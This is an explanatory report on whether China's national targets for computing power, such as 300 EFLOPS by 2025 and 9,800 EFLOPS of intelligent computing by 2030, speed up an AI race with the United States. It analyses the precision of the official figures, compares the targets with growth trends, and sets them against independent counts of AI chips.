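# US–China competition in AI computing power: whether national targets accelerate an AI race

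## What computing power is and what the race claim says

Computing power, or compute for short, is the capacity of chips and data centres to carry out calculations. Artificial intelligence (AI) needs a great deal of it, and the United States and China have more than any other country. Both governments treat it as a strategic asset. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, while China publishes national targets for how much capacity it should have by a given year. In October 2023, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a goal of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, about 50% more than China then had. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the plan with five other government bodies. In September 2026, the ministry's five-year plan for the communications industry,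 *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), set a goal for 2030 of 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing". This is the official Chinese term for computing power on chips suited to AI.

News reports quickly tied the 2023 goal to rivalry with the United States. Business Standard, in India, ran a Reuters story under the title *China targets 50% growth in computing power in race against the US*. The Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times also linked the plan to technological competition with the United States in *China aims to increase computing power by more than 50% by 2025* (2023). The plan itself contains no mention of a rival. The worry behind the headlines is that such targets speed up an AI race, which pushes developers to release systems before anyone has established that they are safe. Whether this worry is justified depends on what the targets measure, what "race" means, and what would have happened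 without the targets.

### Chips, data centres and models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Algorithms are the procedures for learning from data, and compute carries them out. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but the chips that provide compute are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and a large collection of them is hard to hide. This largely explains why governments aim their policies at chips.

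An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that AI uses, mostly huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions done at the same time. The best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was first designed to draw images on a screen. Researchers started training AI systems on GPUs in earnest around 2010 to 2012, and models have since grown so much that a leading one now needs thousands of chips. Engineers connect these chips into a cluster that works as a single system, usually in one place because sending data over long distances takes time. The data centre around the cluster supplies electricity, cooling and network connections. Its customers train and run models there or, as *Compute at Scale* (2023) notes, rent the capacity on to others as a cloud service.

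To train a model, a developer runs data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The compute required grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes through the data. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training a given model ends, but inference continues for as long as people use it, often with many copies running at once.

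A national total for computing power does not separate training from inference. A country could double its capacity and spend all of the increase on serving existing chatbots to more people, and new kinds of AI might arrive no sooner. Inference capacity can also bring new AI forward, though less directly than a training cluster does. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point to o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024, which showed how much extra computation during inference could add to a model's abilities. AI agents that write code also do a growing part of the engineering behind new models, and running those agents is inference too.

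### EFLOPS and precision

One EFLOPS is one quintillion (10^18) calculations on decimal numbers per second. The glossary to MIIT's 2023 plan equates it with about 500,000 mainstream server processors, or 2 million notebook computers. Numbers this large are easy to get wrong. In 2023 TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, described 300 EFLOPS as 3 trillion operations per second, which is too low by a factor of 100 million.

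Computing power figures can also mislead if they omit precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. One third is stored as roughly 0.33325 in 16 bits and roughly 0.33333334 in 32 bits. Much AI work tolerates the less accurate value, and chips process shorter numbers faster. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 100 trillion on 32-bit numbers. A data centre with 2,500 of these chips has 1 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision and a quarter of an EFLOPS at 32-bit precision.

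Official figures mix precisions. The Shenzhen government's plan, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, sets goals of 14 EFLOPS of general-purpose computing at 32 bits, 25 of intelligent computing at 16 bits and 2 of supercomputing at 64 bits. Adding these up to 41 would make little sense. In its 2023 white paper on the growth of computing power, *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023 年）*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, converts everything to 32 bits before adding. The national target for 2030 does not specify a precision. It also covers only intelligent computing, while the 2025 target covered all computing, so dividing the 2030 figure of 9,800 by the 2025 figure of 300 does not give a growth rate. Sastry and colleagues say compute appeals to policymakers partly because it is easy to measure. That is true of a known chip, but it is true of a national total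 only if the statisticians publish how they counted.

### Three things people call a race

People arguing about an "AI race" often conflate ordinary commercial competition, a military arms race, and a contest to reach a powerful technology first.

*AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes the creation of AI tools as largely commercial competition, in which companies try to offer better or cheaper products than one another. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes even the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as mainly between companies based in the United States. AGI means AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. If the passage is right, American developers would be in a hurry even if Beijing had never published a target.

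In an arms race, one government builds weapons that it believes will give it an advantage, and another builds to match. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubts that military AI fits this description. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that are best at putting the technology to use gain the advantage.

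A contest to reach a powerful technology first is different, because the order of arrival is what matters. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that some people see AI this way because AI systems that help to build better ones could set off an "intelligence explosion", which might turn a small lead into a decisive one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Here, "AI race" means a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to gain by arriving first. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on such a race. But an American belief that China is racing could be enough to make the United States speed up, whatever Beijing intends.

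Many scholars reject "arms race" as a label for AI as a whole. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found broad agreement on this point across 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Scharre, in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) raises two more objections, that American and Chinese AI development depend on each other in many ways and that the label treats a bundle of technologies as one. The scholars in Hatz's review do accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military applications.

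Arbel and Tokson reject the word "race" because, they argue, AI has no finish line. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its followers too. Their best example is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later.

This argument is stronger for algorithms than for computing power. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, because such leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how. Their case against a finish line also depends on how far AI can improve itself, which they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit. If they are right, one country is less likely to pull decisively ahead,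 but the country with more chips and electricity keeps its advantage for longer, which gives both governments more reason to care about capacity.

Rejecting the "arms race" label does not remove the danger. Scharre thinks the framing is wrong but still warns that governments may cut corners on testing if they merely perceive a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) similarly argued that the race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Arbel and Tokson describe how the narrative could become real through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each country invests to protect itself, the other sees this as a threat and invests in turn, and both end up less secure.

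### The claim in four links

The claim that national computing targets accelerate an AI race and make AI less safe is really a chain of four causal claims:

1. Because of the target, companies and governments build more capacity than they would have built anyway.
2. The rival country responds, by building more of its own or by restricting the other side's access to chips.
3. Advances in AI come sooner as a result.
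4. Developers release systems with less assurance of safety.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A target may add no capacity if demand from AI companies would have filled the same data centres anyway. If it does add capacity, the rival may ignore it or react to something else, such as an impressive new model. A response can also work against the third link. Export controls, to the extent that they work, slow AI development in the country they are aimed at. Capacity also does not automatically turn into progress. The 2023 Chinese plan called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the data-centre space was in use, which suggests that officials were already worried about idle capacity. And faster progress need not lead to careless release if regulators, customers or the developers themselves insist on the same tests as before.

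The whole chain is therefore less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24% chance. The effect can also shrink from one link to the next, since a small addition to capacity may provoke a small response and speed up AI development very little.

A national target could also accelerate the race without any additional chips, because politicians can use a rival's target as an argument against regulation at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this use of the arms-race story in American politics and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A headline about 9,800 EFLOPS could support that argument just as well if nobody ever built the data centres. Evidence of this effect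 would come from what politicians say and which rules they drop, since chip counts would not show it.

### What "accelerate" requires

A national target accelerates growth in computing power if it makes that growth happen sooner than it otherwise would have. Showing this requires a comparison with the same country over the same years without the target, so it isn't enough that computing power grew after the target was set or that the country met it. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the target, the best available substitute is usually the trend before it was set.

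The 2023 plan set a target for 2025 that was roughly what China would have reached at its existing growth rate. Capacity grew by 9.4% in the first half of 2023, from 180 EFLOPS to the 197 reported in Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). Five more half-years at that pace would have brought it to about 309 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. The 2030 target looks even less demanding compared with recent growth. Intelligent computing capacity stood at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Reaching 9,800 by the end of 2030 takes growth of only about 40% a year.

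The targets may still have had an effect. Earlier state plans may have contributed to the earlier growth, and a growth rate of 177% cannot last. A target below the current trend can still matter if it keeps banks lending and local officials building once private demand cools. The 2026 plan moves toward this with an instruction to build infrastructure "moderately ahead", which the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) translates into English as "moderate overcapacity".

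As a made-up example, suppose China would reach 8,000 EFLOPS in 2030 without a target and 9,800 with one. The target would then add 1,800 EFLOPS. If capacity grew 40% a year, China would reach 9,800 about seven months later without the target, so the target would speed up capacity growth by about seven months. It could speed up AI itself by much less, since data and algorithms also matter.

The same test applies to safety, where it is easier to overlook. American developers also compete with one another, so a hurried release may have nothing to do with China. The last link holds only if competition with China led the developer to test less than it would have under commercial pressure alone.

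## China's computing targets and the official figures behind them

### The 300 EFLOPS goal

The computing goal that drew headlines in October 2023 dates from November 2021, when MIIT set it in *“十四五”信息通信行业发展规划* (2021), its plan for the communications industry from 2021 to 2025. A table in the plan lists 90 EFLOPS of data-centre computing power in 2020 and a target of 300 for 2025, growth of 27% a year. The first broad American controls on AI chips came eleven months after the plan, and ChatGPT about a year after it. Officials therefore chose the target before most of the events that people now associate with an AI race.

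MIIT's 2023 plan repeated the figure and added yearly steps and more signatories. Five other bodies signed it: the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Ministry of Education, the National Health Commission, the People's Bank of China, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). The last two probably matter most for construction, because the central bank influences lending and SASAC supervises the big state telecom operators, which build many of the country's large data centres.

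The plan's yearly targets were 220 EFLOPS in 2023, 260 in 2024 and 300 in 2025. Intelligent computing was to make up 25%, 30% and 35% of those totals, or 55, 78 and 105 EFLOPS. Under these targets, intelligent computing grows by about 38% a year between 2023 and 2025, and other computing by about 9%. The planners clearly wanted a shift toward AI, but they expected ordinary servers to provide most of the capacity in 2025.

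The target did not require China to speed up, since reaching 300 EFLOPS on time took growth of about 18% a year, slightly below the existing pace of about 20%. China had 180 EFLOPS at the end of 2022, already ahead of the roughly 146 EFLOPS expected under the 2021 schedule.

### The 2030 goal

MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, replaces total computing power with intelligent computing in its list of indicators. It has intelligent computing growing from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, a sixfold increase, or about 44% a year. The plan also calls for clusters of 10,000 chips and of 100,000 or more, inference facilities located according to need, and more work on adapting systems to Chinese chips. According to TechNode, China already had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each by mid-2026.

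The plan also forecasts 3.8 trillion yuan (about $566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure over the five years. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives this sum in the same sentence as the 9,800 EFLOPS, so a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of that computing power. According to a note under the 2026 plan's table, the sum covers telecom operators and the larger internet companies. Their infrastructure includes mobile base stations and optical fibre as well as data centres. The sum appears to exclude computing centres paid for by local governments or other kinds of company.

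The same table puts investment in the previous five years at 3.7 trillion yuan, so planned investment rises by less than 3% while AI capacity is supposed to grow sixfold. The 2021 plan had foreseen a much bigger increase, from 2.5 trillion to 3.7 trillion. Companies could achieve the growth in AI capacity by moving money from mobile networks to AI, or by buying chips that do more calculations per yuan. Some of the spending may also come from builders that the statistic doesn't cover. Still, a government that wanted to mobilise the sector for a race would probably have planned to increase investment by more than 0.1 trillion yuan.

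### The targets against the trend

The table collects official figures from several announcements. The last column gives the precision of each figure, since figures at different precisions are not comparable.

| Date | EFLOPS | What the figure covers | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 90 | All data-centre computing | None |
| End of 2022 | 180 | All computing | None |
| June 2023 | 197 | All computing | None |
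| End of 2025 (goal) | 300 | All computing, 35% of it intelligent | None |
| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent computing | 16 bits |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent computing | 16 bits |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Intelligent computing | None |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Intelligent computing | None |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Intelligent computing | None |
| End of 2030 (goal) | 9,800 | Intelligent computing | None |

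Vice minister Zhang Yunming announced the 1,590 EFLOPS figure at a press conference that China Daily (2026) covered. The March figure appears in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The latest figure appears in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) and is up 146% from a year earlier. If that rate continued, China would pass 9,800 EFLOPS in early 2028.

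The 146% growth rate probably won't continue, because it includes the last quarter of 2025, when capacity rose by about half. In the first nine months of 2026, capacity rose by 63%, or about 92% a year. Even at that pace, it would reach 9,800 in the autumn of 2028, two years ahead of schedule. Meeting the target on time requires growth of only about 37% a year from September 2026 onward.

The jump in late 2025 is hard to interpret. The official figure doubled in six months, although in August Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) had reported a far lower forecast for the whole year. Officials labelled both the June and December figures as 16-bit, so a change of precision does not explain the increase. Companies may have installed many chips in those months. The ministry has also been extending its monitoring of data centres, so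 some of the increase could be older capacity that it had not counted before.

The targets in these plans are a poor guide to results, which often far exceed them but can also fall short. The 2021 plan aimed for 60 million gigabit broadband subscribers by 2025, and the 2026 plan reports 240 million. The goal for 5G was for 56% of people to use it, and 85.7% did. The goal for industry revenue was 4.3 trillion yuan, but the 2026 plan reports 3.8 trillion, a clear miss unless the ministry changed the definition between the two plans.

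### How a target reaches the people who build

Chinese plans distinguish binding indicators, which the government commits to meeting, from anticipatory ones, which it expects and hopes companies will meet. The 2021 plan labels computing power as anticipatory. Only two of its twenty indicators are binding: a telecom customer satisfaction score and the prompt handling of complaints about internet services. The 2026 table has no column showing which indicators are binding or anticipatory.

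An anticipatory target still has some force. Under the 2021 plan, local governments and companies must bring their own plans into line with the national one, and the ministry monitors progress and can adjust the goals. The 2026 plan adds mid-term and final evaluations, promises coordinated access to land and electricity, and encourages banks to lend. The tools in MIIT's 2023 plan were mostly financial: government investment funds, green bonds, and permission for suitable projects to raise money through property investment trusts.

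Local governments then write their own versions. Shenzhen published one in December 2023, two months after the national plan. Shenzhen Daily's *City sets target to take lead in computing power* (2023) lists twenty measures and a goal of 500,000 standard server racks by 2025. In *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见* (2025), Shanghai set a goal of 200 EFLOPS by 2027, with more than 70% of it under domestic control, and assigned the work to named districts. China Daily (2026) reported that Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province that specialises in data centres, had more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025 and aims for 190 in 2026.

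According to Zhang and Xu, the city of Jiujiang, on the Yangtze, subsidises computing and refunds part of the electricity bill. It has also set up a 2 billion yuan industrial fund and paid out more than half of it, mainly for power and computing infrastructure.

National officials follow up with narrower programmes too. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a plan to connect public computing centres to one another by 2028, cites the 2023 plan as part of its basis. The *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) invited applications for subsidies to develop faster and more efficient data-centre technology, chiefly for AI training and inference.

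### Can a target below the trend speed anything up?

The case against the idea that targets accelerate the race is that companies might build as much without them. If companies would build 12,000 EFLOPS by 2030 without a plan, a target of 9,800 doesn't change the total. On the figures so far, both Chinese targets look too low to affect how much gets built.

One reply is that the target could keep construction going if demand weakens. If capacity grew by only 20% a year from now on, China would have about 5,600 EFLOPS at the end of 2030, 4,200 short of its published goal. State-owned operators might then face pressure to keep building. But they might not, since the 2025 revenue goal was also anticipatory and the ministry seems to have simply dropped it.

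Another reply is that Chinese officials help allocate land, electricity and credit, so a project that serves a national target may get a grid connection a year earlier. But if the electricity would otherwise have gone to a data centre in the next province, the target has moved capacity without raising the national total. Support like that in Jiujiang adds capacity only where it pays for something the market would not have built.

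Local officials may matter more than either, because they compete with one another over national targets. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), reported that Shenzhen had more than 62 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity finished or under construction in March 2025, against a goal of 25 EFLOPS for the end of that year. Private demand may explain much of that, since Shenzhen has many technology companies.

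Since 2025, however, central officials have often urged restraint. At a conference in August of that year, vice minister Xiong Jijun called for guiding construction "in an orderly way" and for local governments to site their facilities sensibly, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). CAICT warned in its report against everyone rushing in at once and duplicating low-grade facilities. Both appear to think that local governments need no further encouragement to build. The national targets may well affect where data centres are built and whose chips they use more than how much computing power China ends up with.

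### Why the two series cannot be joined

Based on the percentages in the 2023 plan, China would have had about 105 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025. The 2026 plan reports 1,590 EFLOPS for the same date, fifteen times as much. Anyone who treats the two plans' figures as one series will conclude that China wants its AI capacity to grow 93-fold from one target to the next.

At least part of the gap comes from differences in numerical precision. The National Data Administration, another government body, gives the 1,590 figure as 16-bit in its annual report on China's digital development, *数字中国发展报告(2025年)*. Since the 2026 plan starts from the same number, its goal of 9,800 is presumably 16-bit as well.

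The 2023 plan does not state the precision of its EFLOPS figures, but its glossary suggests 32-bit. It equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, each with a peak speed of about 0.1 EFLOPS on 64-bit numbers and twice that on 32-bit numbers, so five of them make one EFLOPS only at 32 bits. CAICT's practice of converting everything to 32 bits also supports this reading.

The difference between 16-bit and 32-bit counting could explain nearly all of the gap or only a small part of it, depending on which speed the statisticians used for each chip. Nvidia's specifications for the A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, give 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 19.5 trillion at ordinary 32-bit precision, a ratio of 16. Multiplying 105 EFLOPS by 16 gives 1,680, slightly more than the reported figure, so the counting method would account for the whole gap. But the A100 also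 has a mode for AI work that takes in 32-bit numbers and shortens them before multiplying, and it runs at 156 trillion operations per second. If the statisticians used that speed, the ratio is 2, and 105 EFLOPS becomes only 210.

*智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号* (2025), an article carried by Huanqiu, reports an estimate from the market research firm IDC that China had 725 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in 2024, up 74% in a year. That implies about 417 in 2023. The 2023 plan's interim targets were 55 for 2023 and 78 for 2024, so IDC's figures were already seven to nine times higher before the building boom of 2025. If the official count on the old basis was close to plan in 2024, a different way of counting accounts for a factor of about nine in the increase between the two plans, and faster growth than planned in 2025 accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.6. This is rough, since IDC may include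 machines that officials leave out, but most of the apparent increase seems to come from the change in counting.

The problem could return before 2030 because developers increasingly use 8-bit numbers, which double computing efficiency again, as an engineer at the Chinese chip company Moore Threads explained in the Henan Provincial Government's article. DeepSeek has said that it designed the 8-bit format of one of its models for the next generation of Chinese chips. The 2030 target does not specify a precision, so switching to an 8-bit count could nearly double China's official capacity without any new chips.

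### Did China reach 300 EFLOPS?

China probably met its 2025 target for total computing power, but the change of measure makes this hard to prove. The 2026 plan, where the result would naturally have been reported, has no 2025 total.

Guizhou's total computing power passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 88 EFLOPS for Jiangsu, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives 60 for Beijing. The combined total of about 298 EFLOPS from just three places suggests that China easily met its national target. But none of the three figures comes with a stated precision, and most of the capacity in Guizhou and Jiangsu is intelligent computing, which measures much higher at 16-bit precision.

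On the old basis, the total is closer to the goal. Dividing 1,590 by the factor of nine from the IDC comparison leaves about 170 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. The 2023 plan implied 165 EFLOPS of other computing for that year, so even without later growth the total would be about 335. With the A100's factor of 16, intelligent computing falls to about 99 and the total to 264, so China would have needed some growth in ordinary servers to reach the goal. The plan projected growth to 195, which would bring the total to 294, just short.

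### Idle data centres

The official figures measure what the chips could do at full speed, not how much they are used. In its November 2025 report, CAICT found that utilisation varied widely and was a particular problem at centres led by local governments or state-owned investment companies. It described a habit of stressing construction and neglecting operation. CAICT gave no national utilisation rate, and the individual centres it named were mostly successes. One in Ningbo had run at more than 80% utilisation since it opened in January 2023, and one in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, passed 80% within three months.

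Other official sources suggest the same difficulty. *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (2026), an article about Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, one of the industry's main centres, praises the city's cheap wind and solar power but says the city still has to improve its utilisation rate. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said in September 2026 that the focus of policy had moved from building facilities to whether companies can find and use them, China Daily reported. MIIT's chief engineer also listed better utilisation among the next steps.

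Yet two months before its warning about weak use, CAICT wrote in *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) that the market's shortage of computing power was growing. Both can be true because training a leading model takes a single cluster of 10,000 or more good chips with fast connections between them, while a small local centre is suitable for adapting or running existing models. A developer who needs the large cluster can't make one by combining twenty half-empty small centres in different cities.

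Even a busy cluster delivers far less than its rated speed, because its chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. CAICT considers 40–50% of theoretical capacity a good result during training. At that rate, a rated 9,800 EFLOPS would deliver about 3,900 to 4,900 EFLOPS.

Idle centres are perhaps the best evidence for the first link of the causal chain, that policy adds capacity, since a company spending its own money would be slower to build what it can't rent out. But the third link looks weakest in these cases, because a half-empty centre does little to bring new AI forward.

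### What the computing power is for

Most of the text in both plans is about ordinary economic uses. MIIT's 2023 plan has separate passages on industry, education, finance, transport, healthcare and energy, which cover uses such as automated mines, high-frequency trading and home appliances. It also has a section on cutting carbon emissions. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) opens its account of the 2026 plan with communications networks. Neither plan mentions AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

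The 2026 plan nevertheless begins by calling the industry a strategic frontier of international competition. The 2021 plan, where the 300 EFLOPS goal first appeared, goes further. It refers to rivalry between great powers and to the industry's "historic mission" to overcome technological chokepoints, meaning technologies for which China depends on others. Since then, American export controls have made AI chips the most obvious example. The competitive language in these plans thus mostly supports self-sufficiency. A country can seek self-sufficiency for defensive reasons, though its rival may not see it as defensive.

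Some evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence comes from its companies rather than its computing targets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts Alibaba among the firms that aim for superintelligence, citing its chief executive's statement that AGI is now its primary objective. Official media also use the language of racing. The article with IDC's figures presents the growth in capacity as Chinese companies investing in a "global AI race". But a company's ambitions do not show that the state has a programme to build superintelligence. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urges the United States to win, wrote conditionally about state mobilization in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines*: "If and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI".

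China's official AI policy mainly aims to spread the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" policy, which Peking University quotes as calling for deep integration of AI into every sector of the economy and society. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the National Data Administration's priority for 2026 was to join AI to the "real economy" of factories, farms and shops. This evidence is also limited, because a telecoms ministry would be unlikely to reveal a secret AGI project in its published statistics. A wide base of users, engineers and data centres would also be useful if Beijing later decided to race.

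Liu Wenqiang, vice president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research body under MIIT, expects inference to take up 85% of China's intelligent computing by 2030, Xinhua reported. His forecast is the best official clue to how China will use the 2030 capacity. It would leave about 1,470 of the 9,800 EFLOPS for training and everything else, less than China's total intelligent computing at the end of 2025. Nearly all of the growth would then go into running models for users, which fits China's effort to spread AI through its economy, though some of that inference could also help develop new models.

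The remaining 15% is also larger than it sounds. A cluster of 100,000 chips as fast as the A100 has a capacity of about 31 EFLOPS, so 1,470 EFLOPS would be enough for 47 such clusters, and newer chips are several times faster. The national total would be almost the same whether or not one of those clusters was training a system its developers hoped would be the first superintelligence.

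## Independent counts of American and Chinese AI chips

To compare China's computing power with America's, researchers have to count both countries' chips in the same way. The main attempt is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, began shipping in 2022. A chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

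### How to count chips from outside

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, which makes its chips fairly easy to count. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to count because the companies design them for their own data centres, so researchers rely on supplier payments, analysts' reports and the size of known sites. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's database span about a factor of two.

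Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, reveals much less, so researchers base their estimates on what its suppliers can make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, based on how many silicon wafers the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can process. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' figures for Chinese memory production.

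Imports are even harder to count because some are illegal. Customs records suggest a gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Every smuggled chip must be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of diverted chips and another from the resale market. The two largely overlapped. The median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of all China's AI computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

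Researchers can use satellite images to check individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) used such images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building to work out how much computing equipment those units could cool. They found four buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested which buildings were running. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time.

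Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, mainly because outsiders cannot see which chips are in the racks or how many racks are full. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is nonetheless among the largest sites in China. A search of the country's main hubs found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

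Site counts could still miss a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because Chinese data are so opaque. Sales and production counts can overstate the computing power in use, since they include chips that are still in boxes or in half-empty centres.

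The H100-equivalent also leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, so the real gap is probably wider than the gap in H100-equivalents. Networking narrows the gap, because Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one fast system, against 72 for Nvidia.

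### Who has how much

Epoch AI's customs-based count, published in October 2026, found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An earlier count of large clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75% and 15%. Both counts put the United States far ahead, but their methods differ, so China's lower share in the later count doesn't show that it lost ground.

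*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a white paper from the Chinese academy CAICT for the claim that China holds 39% of the world's intelligent computing and the United States 31%.

China's official figures make this hard to believe for now. Based on the numbers in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, an H100 performs about 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. It performs half as many at 16 bits, so one EFLOPS takes about 1,000 H100s. The 1,590 EFLOPS that China reported for the end of 2025 therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Google as holding 5 million, or a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at that time. China's share was therefore about 8%.

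This 8% is close to Epoch AI's 10%, although the first comes from Chinese officials and the second from customs records. It also fits the New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents held by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If that figure excludes smuggled chips, adding the median estimate for them gives 1.8 million. So Chinese officials and foreign researchers roughly agree on how much computing power China has. The academy must differ on how much everyone else has, or on the date.

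The date of the academy's count probably matters a lot. The figure appeared in a 2025 paper, so it most likely describes 2024 or earlier. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so most of the chips in today's American total didn't exist when the academy counted.

The academy may also have left out chips that are never sold on the open market. Google's own chips, called TPUs, come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total, and a count based on server sales could miss them. Another possible cause is that the academy converts everything to 32-bit precision. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game card, is rated at about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, more than the H100's 67 trillion, but the H100 is several times faster at the lower-precision numbers that AI uses. A 32-bit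 count can therefore rank gaming cards above an equal number of H100s.

Chinese chips that foreigners overlooked cannot explain the difference. Epoch AI's sales database leaves out smaller Chinese designers. But to lead the United States by 39 to 31 at the end of 2025, China would have needed about 18 million H100-equivalents, eleven times what its own ministry reported.

### The 2030 target in chips

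At 16 bits, the precision used in the official series, 9,800 EFLOPS equals the computing power of about 9.9 million H100s. That is roughly 120 sites like Horinger, or nine like Colossus 2. If officials switched to counting at 8 bits, 5 million H100s would reach the same figure. The table converts other quantities at 16 bits.

| Quantity | Million H100-equivalents | EFLOPS at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
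| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88 | 870 |
| China's official total, end of 2025 | 1.6 | 1,590 |
| OpenAI's computing power, end of 2025 | 1.7 | 1,680 |
| China's official total, September 2026 | 2.6 | 2,592 |
| China's goal for 2030 | 9.9 | 9,800 |
| World total, end of 2025 | 20 | 19,800 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 | 22,700 |

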